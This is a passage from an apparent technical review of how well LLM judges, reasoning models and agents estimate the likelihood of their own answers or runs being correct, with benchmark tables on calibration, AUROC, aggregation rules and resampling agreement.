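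Hsiao found that this advice is out of date for some newer judges. The experiments covered up to 18 models, which judged whether summaries and other texts were faithful to their sources or well written. Only OpenAI provided logprobs across several generations of models, so Hsiao compared the two kinds of score on four OpenAI models. On the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, stated confidence had no clear advantage over G-Eval. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it did better than G-Eval on qualities about which human experts disagreed, such as the relevance of a summary.

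The prompt also affected calibration. Hsiao warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both "True" and "False" before deciding. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8% in tests of factual faithfulness. The longer prompt barely changed the accuracy of newer models but made older ones less accurate, so a developer who tried stated confidence in 2024 and gave up may have had good reason. Hsiao tested judges on other models' text and left out tasks with a checkable answer, such as coding, so the results don't show how well an agent can predict its own failure.

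### What tests, judges and people offer instead

A software test can check whether a run failed, whereas an uncertainty score only predicts it. If the test covers what the customer needs, it catches mistakes even when the model was completely confident. Someone has to write the test first, but it is then easy to rerun.

A score can save at most the cost of the checks it makes unnecessary. In the earlier example with ten runs, having a person check everything cost 10, and using Chow's threshold reduced the total only to 8. If an automated test could find the same failures at a cost of 0.01 per run, testing all ten would cost 0.1, so a score could save at most 0.1.

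This explains the preference for tests better in software development than in other fields. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case because developers can compile the code and run tests on it. A team whose agent handles insurance requests may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or money is lost. A good score would be more useful in such work, where Pan and colleagues found a team using a judge's confidence to decide what experts should review.

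A model judge is useful when nobody can write an exact test. It can compare the customer's request, the agent's answer and any tool results in the transcript. If a flight agent announces a booking but the transcript contains no successful call to the booking tool, a judge can detect the contradiction even if the announcement's token probabilities are high. This requires another model call, which can involve processing a very long transcript.

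But an ordinary judge has only the evidence the developer gives it and, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes, cannot collect more before reaching a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that judges have biases and often reason superficially. One response is to make the judge an agent as well, so that it can open files, run code or query a database. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes a comparison on coding tasks in which such a judge disagreed with the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, against 31% for a single model judge. That comparison used only 55 tasks, and the broader results in *Agent-as-a-Judge* show uneven gains on benchmarks of human preferences, so the near-perfect agreement may not carry over to other work.

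Human reviewers can apply expertise that is hard to put into rules and can approve an action before it takes effect, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Developers limit the reviewers' workload by giving agents less freedom. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some interviewed teams let an agent read data but not change it, or had it work on a separate copy of the system until its changes passed a check. These precautions reduce the damage a failure does, which makes predicting failures less useful.

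A trained verifier, a model that has learned from examples to rate an answer or the steps leading to it, is closer to an uncertainty score. Oh and colleagues point out that developers combine the ratings from a step-by-step verifier, called a process reward model, using the same formulas they use for uncertainty scores, such as the product or the minimum. Unlike an uncertainty score, a verifier can be trained directly to judge correctness. But someone must supply the training examples, and the verifier may need retraining when the tasks change. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used models without additional training, partly because training takes effort and partly because they would have to start again with a new model. Few such teams are likely to train a verifier.

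### How well does each cause explain the change?

The best-supported explanation is that developers lost access to logprobs, the token probabilities behind some of these scores. Official documentation confirms that leading models do not return logprobs, and developers report removing them from working applications for that reason. This explains why developers stopped using token-based scores on those models, but not why a team would reject stated confidence or resampling agreement, which need only the model's text.

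The usual explanation for why developers stopped resampling is cost. Oh and colleagues consider it infeasible for long runs. Yet the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues described the cost of running models as negligible compared with expert labour, and 66% of the agents in the survey could take minutes or longer to respond. Some teams probably have the money and time for a second or third run. They would still need a safe copy of the environment, which may be a greater obstacle than the price of the tokens.

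The unreliability of stated confidence in older models, the difficulty of combining hundreds of token probabilities, and the overconfidence that follows post-training are also well documented, but their influence on developers is an inference. Developers might have avoided the scores for any of these reasons, or might never have considered using them. The widespread use of judges and human review is not evidence that teams had used uncertainty scores before.

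A lack of labelled results may matter as much as any weakness in the scores. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected outputs). Without records of which runs succeeded, a team cannot measure a score's AUROC, correct its calibration or choose a threshold that catches a given share of failures. It can still ask an expert to read the output, and those reviews may provide its first labelled results.

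## Can reasoning models say how likely they are to be right?

Most leading reasoning models don't return token probabilities, so a developer who wants an uncertainty score without much extra compute usually has to prompt the model for a confidence estimate. These estimates are easier to test on questions with known answers than on whole agent runs.

### Reasoning models compared with chat models

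*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of factual trivia and four of multiple-choice exam questions on maths or other subjects. The researchers prompted each model to work out an answer, reason about how sure it was, and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

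In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model beat its chat counterpart on every measure of confidence. The published results give identical figures for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, which is probably a copying error. Leaving out one of them makes the count 27 of 30. These are the trivia results for the other models that have a separate chat version, apart from one more Qwen variant:

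| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, chat | 72% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 52% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, reasoning | 73% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4, chat | 81% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1, reasoning | 82% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5, chat | 72% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
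| EXAONE Deep, reasoning | 69% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Greater knowledge does not fully explain the reasoning models' advantage, since GLM-Z1 got fewer NonambigQA questions right than GLM-4 but its confidence was better by both measures. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the two highest confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range but rarely went below 55%.

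Ranking improved less than calibration for some models. It stayed poor on the non-maths part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions, where the reasoning models' AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.59, little better than chance.

### Why reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from considering alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen's answer was the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes throughout. Its confidence rose after it recalled that he had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again once it ruled Pericles out.

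To test the idea, the team cut the traces off at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence rating at each point. The reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily as the trace went on, but the chat models' scores on NonambigQA were best before any reasoning. Accuracy on these trivia questions hardly changes with reasoning, so most of the reasoning models' improvement must come from their confidence ratings.

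The team then used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and had the model rate its confidence again:

| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
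| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives did the most damage of the three edits. It left only the text that supported the final answer, so one would expect the model to become more confident, since its reasons for doubt were gone. Removing the explicit discussion of confidence made little difference. Removing the hedging phrases made calibration worse but ranking better. After that edit, the model rated almost every TriviaQA answer either 95% or 65%, and the answers it rated 95% were generally right.

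Chat models can get some of the same benefit from examples in their prompts. With three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of a trace did not reliably help.

### Still overconfident when wrong

A reasoning model can be better calibrated than a chat model and still be badly overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five sets of questions. The models often stated a confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Claude was the best calibrated overall and Gemini the worst.

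Calibration looked good mainly where the questions were easy. Across the five sets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was about −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. Stated confidence that hardly changes would produce this pattern. For example, a model that always states 0.9 has an ECE of 0.05 on a set where it answers 95% of questions correctly and 0.50 on a set where it answers 40% correctly.

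Mei and colleagues also gave Claude and o3-mini small, medium and large reasoning budgets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from the small budget to the large one raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered the ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose by more. On the questions that a model got wrong with every budget, accuracy is zero, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

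This fits Yoon and colleagues' results. Extra reasoning helps when it leads to a better answer or a real reason for doubt. When a model doesn't know a fact, more reasoning may only add arguments for its guess.

Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the same model, asked it to find flaws, and had it rate the original answer. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, particularly on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its ratings between 0.90 and 0.95. Hsiao later improved the calibration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge by making it argue both sides. The effect of such prompts therefore has to be measured for each model.

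### Calibration and ranking come apart

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 80 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Each response included a stated confidence and an explanation in which the model was supposed to hedge if unsure. A second model rated how certain the explanation sounded. Where possible, the researchers also computed the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

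A model's calibration gave little indication of how well it ranked its answers. The rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and close to zero for the hedging score. The stated-confidence results for individual models show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 0.055 | 0.776 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 92% | 0.075 | 0.578 |
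| Grok 3 mini | 83% | 0.102 | 0.791 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.119 | 0.755 |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0.161 | 0.757 |
| o1-mini | 71% | 0.218 | 0.776 |

Phi-4-reasoning had a better ECE than o1-mini, but its confidence was far worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its high accuracy may also be inflated. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a rating, and reasoning models often ran out of tokens before finishing, so the remaining questions may be the easier ones.

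On average, the hedging score beat both the stated number and the token probabilities. Much of its lead in AUROC came from weak models. Small models often ignored the required format. The judge rated those responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. For GPT-4.1, the hedging score and the stated number had the same AUROC, 0.748.

Resampling agreement worked better than stated confidence but required more computation. For a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, it had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.689, and needed ten extra answers to every question.

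The average AUROC also varied by subject, and was more than 10% higher in maths, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. Tao and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to estimate on structured problems. A model can check a calculation against its earlier steps, but often has nothing to compare a remembered date with.

Later results on purely factual questions are even worse. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B as a reasoning model on four sets of questions. Its ECE was 0.178 on TriviaQA, where it got 73% of the answers right, and 0.661 on a checked version of SimpleQA, where it got 7% right. A small classifier that read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, was much better calibrated, so the model contained information that its stated confidence left out.

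### Does the number track correctness or commitment?

A model might state high confidence because it is ready to stand by an answer, whether or not the answer is likely to be right. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, with an experiment modelled on research in which a rat chooses between two options and then decides whether to wait for a possible reward or give up and start again.

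The model first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. Neither call mentions the later choice. In a third call, the model sees the question and answer again and decides whether to commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which replaces it with "I don't know". Reasoning models also see their earlier trace in the second and third calls.

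Kumaran tested four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o, and four with it: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B. The questions ranged from trivia to Humanity's Last Exam, a set written by experts to be very difficult. The stated confidence then has two AUROCs, one for predicting which answers the model will withhold and one for predicting which are correct:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

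Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the average gap was 0.16. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations that used reasoning models. The 46 results are not independent, because the same eight models appear repeatedly. The average gap for the token probability of the chosen option was close to zero after temperature scaling.

The gap alone proves little, because it can appear even when the score is a genuine estimate of correctness. Suppose the ten invented runs from the first section are ten answers, and the model withholds every answer with a confidence below 0.65. Confidence then predicts the model's choice perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, because the choice follows directly from the score. Its AUROC for correctness is still 0.79, since even a good estimate of correctness is sometimes wrong. The gap is 0.21, which is larger than Kumaran's average.

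Kumaran therefore examined the part of stated confidence that token probability could not explain. For each model without reasoning, Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from token probability. The residual is the actual stated confidence minus the predicted one. Suppose two answers both have a token probability of 0.8, for which the line predicts a stated confidence of 0.85. If the model states 0.95 for one and 0.75 for the other, the residuals are +0.10 and −0.10. If stated confidence contained extra evidence about correctness, answers with positive residuals should be right more often.

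They were not. These are the median AUROCs over eight combinations of model and question set:

| Score | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after removing token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, after removing stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Given the token probability, the model's stated confidence helped predict what the model would do but added almost no information about whether it was right. Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence is tied to commitment and is separate from the evidence for the answer.

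Another possible explanation is that the model misjudges its chance of being right and uses the same misjudgment for both the rating and the choice. The residual would again predict the choice but not correctness. Kumaran acknowledges that a poor estimate can still count as confidence. For someone looking for wrong answers, the two explanations have the same consequence. If a developer lets the model withhold doubtful answers and then filters the rest by stated confidence, the two filters will overlap heavily.

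### Evidence from inside the model

Kumaran also tested whether the activations of Gemma 4 31B, used without reasoning, could predict if the model would later abstain. A linear classifier, or probe, read the activations just after the model's answer, before any prompt about abstaining. It predicted the later choice with an AUROC of up to 0.94, but correctness with only about 0.66. The choice was much harder to predict from activations at the end of the question, before the answer, where the AUROC was 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness.

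Kumaran used steering to test whether these activations affect the choice to answer or abstain. He took the average difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part shared with token probability. Pushing the activations towards low confidence during the choice made the model abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. This is evidence that something linked to stated confidence influences the choice, although the written rating itself may not.

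The earlier *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between confidence and abstention by asking four models 1,000 trivia questions, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 27B abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence.

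That steering test was partly circular because its direction for high confidence included a preference for not abstaining. The team had found the direction by comparing questions on the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. Kumaran's later test avoids this problem by using activations recorded before abstaining was an option.

The evidence for reasoning models is less complete. The probes and steering covered only models used without reasoning. The residual test also works less well on reasoning models, because their final answers often get a token probability close to 1 whether they are right or wrong. Kumaran tried to avoid this on some sets by cutting traces off at 95% of their length. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where both were available, so it may be the better score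 despite its flaws.

### When a model is too cautious

Models can also state too little confidence. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes an audit of 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Once the answers were known, expert human forecasters compared the agent's reasoning with its final probability.

One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. It then called this ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the probability at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. The agent's estimate was only 3% above the threshold, so a forecast slightly above 50% would have been reasonable, but 25% contradicted that estimate.

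In another case, the agent correctly described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto, but gave this an 8% chance. The Council then adopted one that way. This is weaker evidence, because events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, and an audit of the worst forecasts will tend to pick out those times. The same audit includes an overconfident forecast, which gave an 85% chance to a fall in the Argentine peso that didn't happen. Because the audit covers the worst forecasts, it can't show how common underconfidence is or whether the agent was underconfident on average. It does show that lowering every stated probability would make some forecasts worse.

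### Figures for newer models

The most recent large test, in *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, September 2026), had discouraging results. It evaluated stated confidence on 1,953 answers from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which included images. The AUROC was 0.610 and the ECE was 0.299. The Brier score was 0.326, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50% confidence. The team chose benchmarks on which strong models often fail, so the figures would probably be better on everyday questions.

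The AUROC was 0.645 for GPT-5-mini, 0.637 for GPT-5.2 and 0.569 for Qwen3.5. These are not the newest models. For Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, Hayes and colleagues report how well their own detector worked, but not how well the models' stated confidence did.

That detector, Pinocchio, is a small separate model that reads the question and the answer. Hayes and colleagues trained it on more than 32,000 marked answers from seven models. On the same 1,953 answers, its AUROC was 0.863. It reached 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which was not among the seven. The text of a question and answer evidently contains a lot of information about correctness that stated confidence doesn't reflect. But Pinocchio needs marked answers for training, and its AUROC was only 0.53 on individual reasoning steps.

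### What makes a stated number usable?

For some purposes a good ranking is enough. A reviewer with time to check a tenth of the answers only needs to know which tenth to read. On EntityQuestions, another factual set that Xi and colleagues used, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a very poor ECE of 0.529 but an AUROC of 0.81. A reviewer could use it to decide which answers to check first, as long as they didn't treat a stated confidence of 90% as a 90% chance of being right.

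Calibration matters when someone has to act on a single probability. A chatbot user who reads "90% sure" has no record of the model's past answers to use in correcting that figure.

Stated confidence is often easy to correct afterwards. Hayes and colleagues reduced its ECE from 0.299 to 0.034 with a standard two-parameter correction similar to temperature scaling, but the AUROC stayed at 0.610.

When a model works on a mixture of subjects, however, poor calibration can ruin the ranking as well. In this invented example, stated confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each subject:

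| Answers | Number | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, right | 90 | 0.85 |
| Maths, wrong | 10 | 0.80 |
| Factual, right | 40 | 0.95 |
| Factual, wrong | 60 | 0.90 |

When both subjects are combined in a single list, the 60 wrong factual answers rank above all 90 right maths answers. The AUROC for the whole list is 0.41, worse than chance, although it is 1.0 for each subject alone. Applying a single correction to every score would leave the order unchanged. Correcting each subject separately would fix the order, but the developer would need marked answers from both subjects and a way to tell which subject each new question belongs to.

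## Can a score at the end of a run tell which agents failed?

An agent that changes a flight booking may write twenty completions, with customer messages and database records in between. To give the run a single score, a developer must choose which tokens to count and how to combine the turns. Some of the uncertainty also comes from text the agent's model did not write.

### Uncertainty from the agent, the customer and the tools

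Oh and colleagues write the uncertainty of a run as a sum:

U(run) = U(task and first request) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

A, O and E are the actions, observations and environment states from the first section. U(Aᵢ) is the action uncertainty and U(Oᵢ) is the observation uncertainty. If U is the negative logprob, we can add the terms because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. Suppose the agent's question has a probability of 0.9, the customer's answer 0.5 and the next tool call 0.8. The three terms are then 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22, so about two thirds of the total comes from the customer's answer.

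The agent's token probabilities cover only its own actions. A developer could also have the agent's model calculate how probable the customer's words were, but people don't write the way the model does. Oh and colleagues tested these estimates in a simulation where another language model played the customer, so the customer's real token probabilities were available. The agent's estimates were far from the real values. A separate model, prompted to predict the conversation as an observer, often came closer. Human customers would provide no true probabilities for this comparison.

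Action uncertainty is hard to interpret too. An agent may be unsure whether to ask for a surname or a booking reference when either would do. Asking a question can also remove a doubt that a confident guess would have left in place, but an average over turns does not account for what the agent learned from the answer. Oh and colleagues sketch a formula that subtracts the information gained when an agent asks a question or looks something up, but they do not test it.

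They did test three simple averages on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 each attempted 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks once. Two of the scores averaged the negative logprob or the entropy of the agent's tokens. For the third, the model stated at each turn how likely its current action was to be correct, and the researchers averaged the answers. These are the AUROCs for telling successful runs from failed ones:

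| Agent and tasks | Success rate | Negative logprob | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

All twelve figures lie between 0.47 and 0.69. The last row is weak evidence because Kimi failed only four of the telecom tasks. Only GPT-4.1's scores on telecom had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome. The pilot tested only averages, so another way of combining scores across turns might work better.

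### Changing the aggregation rule can reverse the ranking

Bouchard and Chauhan compared many more scores. Five models (GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) each attempted 478 tasks. Of these, 200 came from BFCL-v4, a test of tool use over several turns, and the rest from the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80% across the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

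For the token-based scores, Bouchard and Chauhan used only the tokens of each tool call or message, leaving out any reasoning before it. They gave each turn a score, such as the product or the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They then used the first, last, lowest or mean turn score as the score for the run.

Two invented runs of three turns show how much this choice matters. In Run 1, the agent first picks between two equally good questions, and the rest goes smoothly. In Run 2, the first question is obvious, but the agent is then unsure which reservation to change.

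| Rule | Run 1 (0.6, 0.9, 0.9) | Run 2 (0.9, 0.7, 0.7) | More confident run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.60 | 0.90 | Run 2 |
| Last turn | 0.90 | 0.70 | Run 1 |
| Lowest turn | 0.60 | 0.70 | Run 2 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.77 | Run 1 |

The same thing happened with real runs. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the turns' products gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first turn's product gave 0.228. A developer could reverse a rule that was always below chance, but a rule can be above chance on some tasks and below it on others. For GPT-4o mini, the lowest geometric mean of any turn had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks.

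Three ways of scoring a turn, four aggregation rules and 20 combinations of model and dataset gave 240 results, of which 91 were below 0.5. Pure noise would put about half the results below 0.5, so that count alone does not show that the scores were misleading. But 21 results had 95% confidence intervals entirely below 0.5, which is stronger evidence because chance would produce only about six. Fifteen of the 21 were on telecom tasks.

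More elaborate rules did not help. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted an earlier method that gives some turns more weight, for example when the conversation has drifted away from the task. On the 15 τ²-bench combinations, the best version had an average AUROC of 0.434, compared with 0.53 for the best simple rule. Picking the best simple rule for each combination after seeing the results would have given 0.62, but a developer cannot do this without labelled runs.

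A good AUROC may largely reflect run length rather than uncertainty. In the telecom domain, Qwen3.5-9B's successful runs averaged 17 turns and its failed runs averaged 25. Treating shorter runs as more likely to succeed gave an AUROC of 0.81, higher than the 0.725 from token probabilities. Across all 15 τ²-bench combinations, turn count gave an average AUROC of 0.66. Turn count predicts failure partly because the benchmark marks a run as failed if it reaches the step limit. A new uncertainty score should at least outperform turn count.

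Task difficulty can also inflate the AUROC. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) recommends also comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of difficulty. A score that only tracks difficulty can still help a reviewer decide which customers' cases to check, but it can't help a harness choose the best of several attempts at one task. Both τ²-bench experiments scored a single run per task for each model, so they can't distinguish detecting failed attempts from detecting hard tasks.

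### Self-assessment and repeated runs

Bouchard and Chauhan also tested self-assessment and resampling agreement. For self-assessment, they used P(True) and stated confidence, both based on the transcript up to the agent's last action. This excluded the customer's reply, which might have revealed the result. For agreement, they ran every task three more times.

| Kind of score | Extra work | Average of the best AUROCs |
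|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | One call | 0.691 |
| Agreement in actions | Three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement in the final message | Three runs and a small language model | 0.603 |
| Agreement in outcome, according to a judge | Three runs and three calls | 0.686 |

These averages are inflated because they use the best score of each kind in each of the 20 combinations. Agreement in actions had four versions to choose from, and self-assessment had two. Self-assessment averages 0.691 this way, but P(True) alone averages 0.64. The judge's score had only one version, so its average of 0.686 is a fairer estimate of what a developer would get.

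Self-assessment also varied greatly between datasets. The AUROC of P(True) was between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models on BFCL-v4, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. On τ²-bench as a whole, it averaged 0.59, lower than the turn count's AUROC. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so its individual results are imprecise. Still, for Qwen3.5-9B on those tasks, the judge's agreement score reached 0.868 while the best self-assessment score reached only 0.430, a gap too large to be due to chance.

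Comparing the sets of tools used in the extra runs, or having a judge compare the outcomes, usually worked best. Comparing the first action was almost useless, because nearly every τ²-bench run begins with a message to the customer. Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge against the final state of the database for 1,365 pairs of runs. Of the pairs the judge labelled equivalent, 88% were, and it identified 93% of all the equivalent pairs.

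Agreement works poorly when an agent usually fails, because failed runs also agree with one another. On τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 40% of pairs in which both failed, and 22% of mixed pairs. Let s be the chance that an extra run succeeds. If these rates held for every task, the expected agreement would be

for a successful run: 0.95s + 0.22(1 − s)
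for a failed run: 0.22s + 0.40(1 − s)

With a success rate of s = 0.7, a successful run would agree with 73% of extra runs and a failed run with 27%, so the score would separate them well. The two agreement rates are equal when s is about 0.2. With s = 0.11, a successful run would agree with only 30% of extra runs and a failed run with 38%, so the failed run would look safer. GPT-4o mini succeeded on 11% of the telecom tasks, and its judged agreement there had an AUROC of 0.342.

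More extra runs help on average. On τ²-bench, the judge's score rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three. Another method avoids the extra runs by having a model predict how much they would agree. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested this on agents that analyse data. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions would reach a more positive conclusion. When the data contained a real effect, the estimates correlated only 0.34 with the actual results, and most were between 30 and 70.

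Agreement scores can be used even when token probabilities aren't available. Most deployed agents use a provider's built-in tool calling, which may not return probabilities for the tool call. Bouchard and Chauhan had the agents write their actions as plain text to get comparable probabilities from all five models. On retail tasks with GPT-4o mini, the judge's score was almost the same with built-in tool calling (0.761) as with text (0.759).

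### Coding agents that expect to succeed

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on harder work. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The changes average 107 lines of code across about four files.

A second agent, running the same model, estimated the chance of success. Before the run it had only the task and the existing code. During the run it saw the steps so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's length. After the run it saw the task and the patch, meaning the finished set of code changes. It could read files but not run any code, so it could not find out whether the tests passed. Each cell gives the average estimate and the AUROC:

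| When and how | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| 25% of the way | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| 50% of the way | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% of the way | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the run | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the run, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
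| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After the run, the average estimates of success were more than twice the actual success rates, and the AUROCs were close to chance. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful runs were below 30%.

For all three models, estimates made before the run ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made afterwards, but none of the differences is statistically significant. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex after the run is wide, from 0.46 to 0.70. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. The estimate before the run was 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting in the underlying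 browser engine and had no way to look it up. After reading the patch, the second agent judged the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Confidence usually fell during the runs, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Its average estimate was only 10 points above its actual success rate of 27% at the 50% checkpoint and 10 points below it at the 75% checkpoint, but the AUROC was 0.52 both times.

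Using several models did not solve the problem either. Before the runs, the three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed or fail for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A preference for their own work also does not explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 percentage points respectively.

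### Looking for bugs

The last method in the table prompts the second agent to search for edge cases, gaps and other flaws in a patch before giving an estimate, rather than just to review the patch and judge whether it is correct. On a task from the online catalogue Open Library, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field from its output, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per task on average, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

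Calibration improved for all three models. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But a prompt can achieve this just by lowering every estimate, since the original estimates were all too high. To detect failures better, it has to lower the estimates for failed runs more than those for successful runs.

For GPT-5.2-Codex it did not. Its estimates fell by 11 points for successful runs and 12 for failed ones. A simple correction called Platt scaling did much better on calibration, with an ECE of 0.01. It fits two numbers, a and b, to runs with known results:

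logit(new) = a · logit(old) + b, where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

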